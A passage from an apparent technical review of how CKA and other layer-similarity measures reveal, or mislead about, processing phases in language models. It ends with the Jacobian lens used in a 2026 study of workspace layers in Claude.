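The diagonal entries are all 1 because each step is compared with itself, so they carry no information. Two blocks lie along the diagonal, one covering the first two steps and the other the next five. The second and third steps, on either side of the boundary, differ in how similar they are to every step in the model.

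*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) turns this into a number. If M is the matrix, the transition score between layer ℓ and the next one is the distance between their rows:

δ(ℓ) = √( Σⱼ (M(ℓ+1, j) − M(ℓ, j))² )

In the simplified matrix, the score peaks clearly at the boundary, where it is 1.25, compared with 0 between the first two steps and 0.07 between neighbours in the second block.

Some matrices have no peak in the transition score. Suppose that similarity falls by 0.02 for every layer of distance in a 36-layer model. Neighbouring layers score 0.98, the first and last layers score 0.30, and the transition score is 0.12 everywhere. The matrix is bright along the diagonal and fades steadily towards two of its corners. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens,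 with a strong diagonal and nearby layers more similar than distant ones. Layers form a block only if those at opposite ends also resemble each other, because small changes between neighbours add up.

A checkerboard pattern in a similarity matrix usually means that the activations were taken from different kinds of points in the network. Nguyen and colleagues got this pattern because they included activations from inside each residual unit as well as the unit's summed output.

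Large blocks can also contain sub-blocks in which activations change even less from layer to layer. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) looks for these in a model's middle stage by measuring the cosine of the angle between a token's activations in successive layers (cosine similarity). It calls layers "idle" where the cosine exceeds 0.95, as in layers 23 to 28 in one case, and "active" otherwise. "Idle" is too strong a word for this evidence, because a layer could add a vector a third as long as the residual stream, at right angles to it, and the cosine would still be about 0.95.

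### Three phases within one model

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) is the widest survey of single models, covering thirteen language models. It describes an early phase, a large middle block and a late phase. To measure how far similarity extends, it takes the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 and divides the number of non-adjacent pairs by the number of adjacent ones. The ratio ranges from 3.6 in Qwen3-4B to 15.9 in SmolLM3-3B.

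If all the similar pairs lie in one block of k layers, there are k − 1 adjacent pairs and (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 non-adjacent pairs, so the ratio of non-adjacent to adjacent pairs is (k − 2)/2. A ratio of 15.9 then implies a block of about 34 layers, nearly the whole of SmolLM3-3B, and 3.6 implies a block of about nine. But a model with no blocks can also produce the lower ratios. If each layer of a 48-layer model resembled only its five or six nearest neighbours on either side, the ratio would be between 3.8 and 4.7, and Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, has a ratio of 4.35. The matrices themselves are therefore better evidence of blocks than this ratio.

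In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) also report three phases, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization. They ran Wikipedia articles through four models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, a small Llama and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) and compared layers using CKA with an RBF kernel. Similarity was high within each phase and changed most at the transitions, but they do not name the layers where the phases meet.

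A second measurement gives a better idea of the location in GPT-2. For each of its 12 layers, Fu and colleagues fitted the linear map that best predicts the next activations from the current ones, then counted how many of 768 directions the map transmits with appreciable strength. The count is 683, 740 and 728 in the first three layers, drops to 323 in the fourth, and then climbs steadily to 756 in the last. The drop supports a boundary a quarter of the way through the model, but the climb has no second jump, so any line between compression and specialization is somewhat arbitrary. The compression also depends on the method. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with an approximation of the RBF kernel, the kind of kernel used for their CKA matrix, the count stayed high at every depth.

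Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used cosine similarity in *The Birth of Knowledge* and got a very different division. They gave Pythia-12B, a 36-layer open model, about 26,000 multiple-choice exam questions and compared the layers' activations at the final token. Layers 1 to 3 resembled the token embeddings, layers 4 to 35 (89% of the layers) formed what they call the processing core, and layer 36 was separate from both groups.

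They also examined the core with sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe an activation using a few active features. They trained one on each of several layers and checked how strongly its features responded at other layers. Features from layers 10 and 15 responded mainly near those layers, even though both layers are well inside the core. Responses of features from the earliest layers weakened through the middle of the model and partly recovered at the output. A layer in a large, coherent block can therefore hold content that distant layers in the same block do not hold in the same form. However, the autoencoders were coarse, because each could use only one of 512 features at a time. A feature may also stop responding because the model has moved the content to another direction.

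### Matching layers in different models

If these phases reflect how language models work in general, models trained separately by different companies should go through similar phases in the same order. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this on 24 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of another, so the grid was often rectangular and its diagonal no longer had to be bright.

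They measured nearest-neighbour overlap rather than CKA, using the last-token activations of 2,048 web texts and ten neighbours for each text. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, compared with an average of about 0.05 expected by chance. Many of the shared texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so at this depth the models may have been grouping texts by a superficial feature. At layer 30 of the Llama model, the same text had ten different neighbours, six of which were also its neighbours at layer 40 of the Gemma model.

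For every pair of models, layer pairs near the diagonal had more neighbours in common than other layer pairs did. The largest p-value was 0.0048, in a test that allowed for the dependence between adjacent layers.

Matching layers lie at only roughly proportional depths in different models. In the ice-climbing example, the two matching layers are 31% and 48% of the way through their models. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model matched a few in the smaller one. Across their models, they found that roughly the first 15 to 20 layers correspond one to one. These layers make up 47% to 63% of a 32-layer model but only 19% to 25% of an 80-layer one. A boundary given as a share of depth may therefore come earlier in a larger model, even if the early layers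 have the same function in both.

The recurrent model described above departs further from the rule that layers at similar relative depths match best. Its last step is most similar to layer 11 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and no step has a similarity above 0.50 with any layer after layer 20. Mahaut and Baroni found that image models generally followed the rule, but the layers of one trained to predict the next pixel were so similar to each other that they all matched a given layer of another model about equally well.

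Layer similarity also depends on the input text. Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with the version trained to follow instructions. On web text, the two matched at every depth, but on prompts that contained instructions, their late layers were much less similar. When one model read English book passages and another read the German translations, the diagonal was weak but still visible, and the middle layers of one model were more similar to the middle layers of the other than to its early or late layers. The arrangement of activations in the middle layers therefore cannot depend entirely on wording.

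Wolfram and Schein found that matched layers agreed about equally well at all depths. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), which used representational similarity analysis (RSA), found that agreement between models declined with depth. Both results could be true, because RSA also includes the more distant texts, which the late layers of different models may arrange differently.

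The RSA study also tested scrambled sentences. In the first layer, agreement between models was almost as high for these as for intact sentences, but it fell with depth for the scrambled ones. Early agreement therefore seems to depend mostly on which words are present and little on how they combine. This makes similarity in the early layers weak evidence of integration, even when it appears in separate models.

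### Where the boundaries fall

Expressed as a share of depth, the boundaries in these studies differ widely:

| Model | Measure | First boundary | Second boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, fine-tuned (24 layers) | CKA, classifier token | 42% | None |
| Recurrent transformer (7 steps) | CKA | 29% | None |
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | Strong directions in each layer's linear map | 25% | No clear jump |
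| Pythia-12B (36 layers) | Cosine similarity, final token | 8% | 97% |

The models, measures and inputs all differ from row to row, so we can't tell which of them moves the boundary. Cosine similarity, unlike CKA, does not subtract the average activation, so a large component shared by all texts could make layers 4 to 35 of Pythia look alike regardless of what the texts say. Layer 36 might stand apart partly because of the normalization that many models apply after their last layer. In ALBERT, the late block appeared only with fine-tuning, so there is no reason to expect a boundary at the same depth in a model that generates text.

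Similarity between layers could also depend on where activations are recorded. Fu and colleagues recorded layer outputs before they were added back to the residual stream. Successive states of the stream look alike even when the layers do different things, because they share everything that earlier layers added. These outputs don't have that overlap, so they should show sharper changes between layers.

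Most of these studies also identify blocks by looking at the plotted matrix. A numerical rule is easier to reproduce, but it still requires a threshold, and the result can depend heavily on which one is chosen. Lee and colleagues used such a rule to select the layers that reasoning training had most reorganised. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the threshold from 60% to 90% of the peak shrank the selected range from 28 of the 32 layers to five.

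### What the names of the phases rest on

Mahaut and Baroni contrast three accounts from earlier work of what the layers in a block do. All three predict a bright square, so the square alone doesn't distinguish between them. Nguyen and colleagues saw blocks as redundancy in networks with more capacity than they need. Others have found that similar middle layers preserve meaning across languages and across text and images. The third account holds that these layers gradually build up features that later layers will use.

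The names that researchers give to phases often imply more than the matrix alone shows. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* bases the terms "embedding", "processing" and "output" on the matrix and the position of the layers. The linear maps separately support Fu and colleagues' term "compression", at least in GPT-2. But Fu and colleagues took their more specific labels for GPT-2's layers, including "context integration" for the eighth to tenth, from earlier research on other models, chiefly BERT. They did not measure whether those layers integrate context.

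Sawmya and colleagues have better grounds for calling the first layers of Pythia "input-like", since these layers directly resemble the embeddings. The term "processing core" means little more than that the remaining layers resemble one another.

Phang and colleagues suspected that the late layers of a fine-tuned model add little to its answers. To test this, they skipped the top layers and fed earlier activations straight into the component that produces the answer. With four of its 12 layers skipped, RoBERTa scored 95.5 on classifying Yelp reviews, compared with 96.1 for the full model. ELECTRA, whose similarity matrix mostly lacked blocks, did very badly when they skipped almost any number of layers. The matrices correctly predicted which models could do without their last layers, but this does not show what the earlier layers do.

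### Testing a range of layers by moving its weights

Lee and colleagues carried out a more demanding test, using CKA matrices with 11 sampling points per layer and up to 528 rows. They borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to describe how regions of the cerebral cortex relate to one another, instead of looking for blocks. They kept the strongest 10% of entries in each row, measured how similar the resulting rows were to one another, and converted these similarities into probabilities for a random walk between sampling points. An eigenvector of the resulting probability matrix gives each point a coordinate, and points with similar relationships to the rest of the model get similar coordinates. This "principal gradient" places the layers along a continuous axis, so it does not require sharp boundaries.

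In the six pairs of base and reasoning models, the gradient had a similar shape before and after reasoning training, but the coordinates of some layers had moved. In each pair, Lee and colleagues selected the one continuous range of layers where the movement was largest. These ranges covered 15% to 35% of the layers. They began between 40% and 74% of the way through the models and ended between 55% and 96%, so they do not identify a common middle region. Unlike the blocks in other studies, which show where one model stays the same, these ranges show where two models differ.

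To check whether the ranges mattered, Lee and colleagues copied the weights of those layers from each reasoning model into a third version of the model, trained to follow instructions, without further training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems they had used to find the ranges, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. On 413 other problems from the same benchmark, it rose in five of the six models. In all 18 combinations of model and test, copying the selected range gave better results than the average from copying ranges of the same width at other positions.

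Choosing layers by the gradient also worked better than choosing them by raw changes in the CKA matrix it came from or by changes in their weights. When Lee and colleagues chose the layers whose rows in the matrix had changed most, the resulting models scored 4.9 points lower on average. When they chose the layers whose weights had changed most, the models scored 7.1 points lower.

These results support the name "reasoning-related region" better than a similarity matrix could, but the region depends on which models are compared. When Lee and colleagues used the instruction-trained model as the reference instead of the base model, the method picked entirely different layers in three of the six cases. In a separate study of OLMo 3 7B, they followed layers 8 to 14 through training. Using the finished model's weights for those layers raised the number of correct answers from 34.7 to 41.7 out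 of 87, but using its weights for layers 22 to 28 raised it to 44.7.

Copying weights into a model also gives different information from taking them out. In a Llama model trained on medical questions, the method selected layers 13 to 18. Copying these layers into the general model that the medical model was trained from raised accuracy on a medical exam by 6.4 points. When Lee and colleagues instead replaced them with the general model's layers, the medical model's accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 0.9 points. The layers carried medical ability that the general model could use, but the medical model did not depend on them for its own ability.

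## When does a block of similar layers mislead?

A bright square in a layer similarity matrix means that a run of layers arranges the test items in much the same way. Layers can score as highly similar while doing different work, and scores can also be low when little of importance has changed between layers. Researchers often read more into a bright square than it shows. For example, *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, which uses such matrices to choose which layers to merge when compressing a model, describes CKA as capturing "functional equivalence".

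### Each layer inherits what came before

Successive states of the residual stream look alike even if the layers between them have done important work, because each state still contains most of what came before. To see how strong the effect is, let X be the centred activations at one layer and S the sum of everything the model adds between that layer and a later one. The later layer's activations are then X + S, and the shorter formula for linear CKA becomes

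CKA = ‖A + Bᵀ‖² / (‖A‖ · ‖A + B + Bᵀ + C‖)

where A = XᵀX is the inherited part, C = SᵀS is the added part and B = XᵀS measures how far the two vary together. Without S, only A remains and the score is 1. When S is small, the shortfall is roughly

1 − CKA ≈ ½ Q² sin²Ψ

Here Q is the size of XSᵀ + SXᵀ, the main change in the Gram matrix, relative to the original Gram matrix XXᵀ. Ψ is the angle between these two matrices when each is flattened into a vector. Because Q is squared, halving what the layers add cuts the shortfall to a quarter. If the layers add only in directions that the stream wasn't using, Q is zero, and the shortfall depends on the fourth power of the size of what they add.

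That last case can hide integration, because the model can combine two pieces of information in a step that hardly changes the matrix. In the four-prompt example, the purely synergistic step adds s = (1, −1, −1, 1), which records whether x (the creature) and y (the body part) match. The score was 0.82 when s was added at full strength, but it is 0.985 at half strength, although a linear probe could still recover s perfectly.

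Accumulation alone can also produce something like a block. Suppose every layer adds a vector of the same average size, unrelated to everything before it and spread evenly over all directions. With many items, and ignoring the embedding, the CKA between layer ℓ and a later layer m is then ℓ/m. Layers 5 and 10 score 0.50, while layers 40 and 45 score 0.89. The later pair scores higher only because each layer adds the same amount of new content to a larger total.

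*No Free Efficiency* (2026) is more careful than most in noting that a high score means only that two layers preserve a similar geometry, not that one is a copy of the other. It still takes extensive similarity among late layers as evidence that they refine features very little, a conclusion that would be wrong in both examples above.

One remedy is to compare what the layers add to the residual stream instead of the running total. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) does this with attention and MLP outputs when it compares models trained from different random weights. Lee and colleagues sample 11 points in each layer. Only the normalized inputs to attention and to the MLP are direct readings of the residual stream; the others include the queries, keys and values and the intermediate stages of the MLP. Such comparisons reduce the problem but don't remove it, because every layer computes its output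 from the same stream, and several layers may respond to the same dominant feature.

### A few large directions can decide the score

Now let s stand for something incidental, such as a full stop that ends the first and last prompts but not the other two. One layer holds x (the creature) and 10s, and another holds y (the body part) and 10s. The layers have only the full stop in common, since the creature and the body part are unrelated. Their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, but it would be 0 without s.

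Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, give a form of linear CKA that explains this:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal components of the two layers, written as patterns of values over the items, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the amounts of variance they explain. In the example, s has 100 times the variance of x or y, so the overlap between the two copies of s has 10,000 times the weight of any overlap between x and y. When each layer's first component explains nearly all of that layer's variance, CKA is approximately the squared cosine between the two first components.

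Nguyen and colleagues used this to explain the blocks they had found earlier in image classifiers. In a 164-layer network, most images had small values along the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. Those few looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

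A plain blue image activated the layers of the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, so the block reflected a real but very simple feature of the data. When Nguyen and colleagues penalized any first component that explained more than 20% of a layer's variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall. However, they studied image networks that were large for their training data and left language models for later work.

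In language models, the first token of a text, usually a marker for its beginning, can be a dominant item. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured six models and found that this token's activation grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. They prove that a single direction must account for at least c/(c + 1) of the activations' total squared length, where c is the squared length of the first token's activation divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the first token's activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99.9%.

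If a researcher treats every token as an item, all the layers with such an outlier have nearly the same Gram matrix apart from its scale, so their CKA will be close to 1 whatever the other 999 tokens contain. Centring doesn't help, because subtracting the average over 1,000 tokens removes only a thousandth of the outlier.

These very large values are known as massive activations. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), once they appear, the affected token's activation keeps much the same size and direction through the following middle layers, and is similar for different inputs. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the growth in Llama 3 8B by setting the first layer's MLP output for the first token to zero. The entropy of the activations, which measures how many directions they use, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

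Massive activations could therefore account for part of the three-phase pattern in CKA matrices. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that they appear in the first 20% of a model's depth, and that other tokens' vectors grow to a similar length over roughly the last 15%. In Pythia-410M, they appear at layer 5 regardless of the text. A block boundary at such a depth may reflect only the appearance of one outlier. In the four-prompt example, a layer that holds x and y has a similarity score of only 0.014 with a layer that holds x, y and 10s. The full stop produces a sharp boundary, while the synergistic step, at half strength, produces almost none.

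Using only the last token of each prompt avoids the first-token outlier, but a few dimensions may still dominate. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) averaged the size of each dimension over tokens and layers in five language models, and the largest average was 32 to 83 times the median. They also found that middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B reached a CKA of 0.99, although the models scored 24.5% and 82.9% on a standard set of mathematics problems. Leaving out the largest 1% of dimensions in each model (20 in the smaller and 25 in the larger) changed which layers matched best and brought the matches closer to equal relative depth.

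### Changing the matrix without changing the model

Large shifts can lower CKA as well as raise it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove what happens when one copies a set of centred activations and moves some of the items a long way in one direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

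ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √D

where ρ is the share of items that move, m is their average activation before the move, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activations and D is the effective number of dimensions. If one typical item out of 10,000 moves and the activations have 100 effective dimensions, the limit is about 0.001. The other 9,999 items are exactly where they were, and the next layer would ignore the shift completely if its weights didn't read that direction.

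Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and shifted the representations of a group of images in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell to nearly 0, yet a single linear classifier still labelled both with more than 90% accuracy. In a test on artificial data, RBF CKA also fell, except with a bandwidth so narrow that the measure was much less informative in other ways.

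They also trained a network to change its own similarity matrix while keeping its outputs. The original network classified 85.9% of images correctly, compared with 85.5% for a version whose layers all looked alike and 85.4% for one whose layers looked as different as possible. Other versions had matrices that resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one of the modified networks, training had moved a group of images from a single class far away from the rest, although the objective didn't require that method.

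Davari and colleagues also compared a normally trained network with one that had memorized random labels and one that had no training. The three networks' early layers had fairly high CKA scores with one another, but their filters looked very different and weren't equally useful for classification. High similarity between early layers is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same thing. An early block can mislead in language models too, as happens with Gemma 4.

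Massive activations arise in ordinary training, and they are a very similar kind of shift to the ones Davari and colleagues describe. Davari and colleagues accept that some of their changes may not occur in many applications, and language models are not trained to produce a chosen picture, such as a carrot, in their similarity matrices.

### Similar activations, different computations

Even without a dominant direction, two sets of activations can be similar when the computations that produced them differ. In a simple example from Mahaut and Baroni, one model could sort objects by shape and then by color, another could sort them by color and then by shape, and both would end with the same representation.

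Usama and Chang gave 14 language models from eight families 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The mean CKA between models was higher on problems that at most four of them solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). One might expect the opposite if similar activations reflected similar reasoning. Pairs of models also had higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906).

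They then divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The models' mean CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. So the models encoded the problems in similar ways but diverged as they moved towards an answer.

The difference between hard and easy problems is less certain than the drop along the layers. Some of the similarity is probably finite-sample bias, since each group had little more than 200 problems. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584). But within individual subjects, the difference was clear only for science and misconceptions. It was negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where similarity was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods,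 so models that succeed have to work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs a separate test.

They tested function more directly by intervening on the models. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness also predicted another's 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the probe used, only 1.5% of answers changed in a first test that had few suitable problems, and 5.5% changed in a larger one. The models had some information in common about whether they would be right but made little use of it, at least in this linear form.

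These comparisons are between different models, whereas a block of similar layers lies within one. Similarity could match function more closely there, because the layers share a residual stream and the same later layers read it. But Yang and colleagues show that similar layers can have very different roles. The middle layers of their two models had an average CKA of 0.98, yet the models differed in when their results became readable in words. On the prompt "3*2+2=", the J-lens showed the intermediate 6 and then the 8 in successive layers of the smaller model. In the larger one, nothing readable appeared until the 8 in the last two layers. On similar sums, however, a linear probe could already read the intermediate result from the larger model's ninth layer with 94% accuracy.

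Yang and colleagues also trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one's activations. Its score on the mathematics problems rose from 25.4% to 46.2% in ten steps and then collapsed to 11.3%. During the collapse, the similarity that the training maximized (cosine similarity, not CKA) kept rising, from 0.97 to 0.98.

### Inputs, positions and missing layers

A similarity matrix depends on both the model and the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that the blocks in networks trained on one set of photographs remained when they added noise or used photographs of other objects, but the matrices changed considerably with microscope images of tissue. The number of inputs matters too, even after debiasing. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models settled at about 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a narrow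 bandwidth needed 30,000. The narrow kernel depends more on fine detail, so it is more sensitive to which images are in the sample.

In language models, whether the data include the massive activation on the first token depends on which token positions the researcher uses. How the researcher averages the scores also matters. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which studies how instructions placed before a question change a model's activations, computes CKA over the tokens of each question separately and then averages the scores of 100 questions. This measures how the tokens within a question relate to one another, but not how the questions differ.

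Researchers sometimes save time by measuring only some of the layers, which limits how precisely they can place a boundary. Usama and Chang report that the difference between hard and easy problems peaks at layer 18 on a scale of 20, but they measured only five evenly spaced depths, so the true peak could be several layers away. In a 48-layer model sampled at every fourth layer, a block of three layers could fall between two samples and be missed. Sampling can also make a gradual change look abrupt.

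### The case for keeping the measure

These faults don't mean that CKA computes the wrong number. Its defenders can reply that when a block comes from blue backgrounds, the layers do share their largest direction, and the mistake is to call that a stage of processing. CKA also did well in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, where the right answer is known, and Nguyen and colleagues chose it for their first study of blocks because of those results. Davari and colleagues say they don't want to discredit CKA. They advise caution, especially with models whose training procedure is unknown, and recommend using several measures.

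The case for a second measure is older than their paper. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, point out that the common measures often disagree on basic questions, including whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. The following controls each address a different fault, and each leaves something open:

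| Control | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA, with enough items | Scores inflated by too few items | Dominant directions |
| Removing the largest components, dimensions or items | Dominance by a few of them | Whether the model uses what was removed |
| The same architecture with random weights | Similarity due to the architecture | Massive activations, which form in training |
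| Permutation test, with the items shuffled in one layer | Agreement by chance | Similarity inherited through the residual stream |
| A second measure | Effects of how CKA weights directions | Faults that both measures share |

A matrix computed without the largest dimensions shows how the rest of the activations are arranged, but those dimensions can be more than noise. When Yang and colleagues repeated their imitation training without them, the final score fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. Researchers should therefore report the matrix both with and without these dimensions.

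The random-weight control does not account for massive activations, because these appeared only after about 1,000 training steps in the two Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked. A permutation test is useful for comparing separate models, but two layers of one model will nearly always pass it, because so much of the earlier layer's output carries over to the later one.

A second measure helps only if it has different weaknesses. For the two layers that share nothing except 10s, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 2, and nearest-neighbour overlap is perfect, so both measures, like CKA, make the layers look almost identical. CCA and RSA each give 0.5. The choice can also matter in practice. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* groups layers by cosine similarity, but this gave unusable groups in four of its 13 models, and the method switched to CKA. *The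 System Prompt Illusion* goes further than most studies by supplementing CKA with Procrustes analysis, cosine similarity and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes.

### From "alike" to "integrated here"

A clear block in the middle of a model doesn't show that the model integrates information in those layers, even if the similarity matrix passes every check. When a model combines two pieces of information, it usually changes how the items relate to one another, so a large integration step should appear as a change between layers, at the edge of a block or before it. A small one, like the half-strength synergistic step, could happen anywhere inside the block.

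If integration means pooling information from several positions, the attention patterns that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured suggest that it happens in the early layers, where attention is spread over many tokens. When the massive activation appears, many heads attend mainly to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that models mix information broadly in at most the first fifth of their layers and then largely stop until the last 15%. If that is right, a long middle block begins roughly where most of the pooling ends.

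Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' measure of mixing shows how widely the heads spread their attention, but not whether the model combines what they collect. A head that attends to a single earlier position could still fetch "spider" from "webs" and supply what the answer needs. They also cite *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* in support, which found that models shift from computing for future tokens to computing for the current one. But that shift comes around the middle of the network. If it marks the end of most work across positions, much of that work happens inside a long middle block rather than before it.

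Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations, and the classifiers performed best on layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the models. The middle layers therefore hold useful content in an accessible form, but they could have received it from earlier layers or produced it themselves. To find out which, researchers would need to block the transfer of information at one depth and check whether the later layers still contain the combined result.

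## How was CKA used to mark out workspace layers in Claude?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 study of Claude, compares layers by the directions each one uses for words, whereas most layer similarity matrices compare activations. These directions come from the Jacobian lens, so how to interpret the blocks in the similarity matrix depends on how that lens works.

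Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model, and the sampled layer before it is 33. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless stated otherwise.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to turn an activation into words. It applies the unembedding matrix, W_U, to the residual stream vector at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives each token a score, called a logit.

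The logit lens works only if the earlier layer uses roughly the same direction for a word as the last layer. Layers near the end of a model usually do, because few layers remain to change the direction. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude a question that required it to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

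A model with only two numbers in its residual stream can illustrate the problem. Suppose the unembedding matrix has three rows, one for each word:

```
 spider    0   1
 ant       1   0
 tax      -1  -1
```

Suppose also that a middle layer represents a spider as (3, 0) and the later layers turn this into (0, 3). "Spider" then scores 3 and "ant" scores 0 at the end of the model, but the logit lens gives "ant" 3 and "spider" 0 when applied to the middle layer.

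The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers do. If one makes a small change to the vector at a middle layer, the final vector changes too. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change: each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. In the example it is

```
 J  =   0  -1
        1   0
```

Multiplying (3, 0) by J gives (0, 3), and the unembedding matrix then gives "spider" the highest score, as it should.

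In a real model the Jacobian differs from text to text, so the lens uses an average:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average, E, covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. (For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the next-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.) The lens then turns an activation h into a probability for each token:

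lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual normalization before the unembedding, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

The product W_U J_ℓ has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ, called the J-lens vector for that token. In the example, the J-lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0), the direction the middle layer uses for spiders.

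Averaging over texts separates a representation's general effect from its effect in a single text. A "spider" representation may make "8" more likely in one text and "web" more likely in another. Averaging shrinks these effects but preserves the tendency to say "spider". Including later positions lets the lens detect words that the model is not about to say. In the external commentary on the study, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", even though the next word is unlikely to be "basketball".

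Another method, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts the next token better than the logit lens or the J-lens, but it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On the Mars question, it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. Nanda explains that a trained map picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including the results of later computation. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that later computation.

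Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered more of the concepts than the other two on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

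### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so nearly any activation is some combination of J-lens vectors. The J-space contains only the activations that combine a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients.

If the limit were one vector, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, one per token. With a limit of two, it would also include the wedge between every pair of rays. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, contains the sum of any two activations in it. The J-space is not a subspace, because the sum of two of its activations may need 50 vectors and so fall outside it.

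An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it. Gurnee and colleagues found that this component never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, after allowing for what the same number of random directions would explain. Most of the variation is therefore outside the J-space.

The vocabulary also limits what the J-space can include. In another of the commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues distinguish it from a hypothetical "W-space" that contains whatever the model really uses as a workspace. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have their own J-lens vector although they mean the same thing, while "sheepdog" may have none because it is not a single token. Butlin and colleagues think part of the J-space probably approximates part of the W-space.

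### What does CKA compare here?

In the earlier CKA calculations, each item was a prompt or a position in a text, and its row was an activation. Here each item is a token in the vocabulary, and its row is that token's J-lens vector. Before centring, the Gram matrix for layer ℓ is

K_ℓ = (W_U J_ℓ)(W_U J_ℓ)ᵀ = W_U (J_ℓ J_ℓᵀ) W_Uᵀ

CKA compares layers using each layer's matrix of similarities between word directions, such as those for "spider" and "ant". Two layers get a high CKA score if words with similar directions in one layer also have similar directions in the other. The matrix W_U is the same for every layer, so any difference comes from J_ℓ J_ℓᵀ. This product describes how strongly small changes at layer ℓ can affect each part of the final vector, on average.

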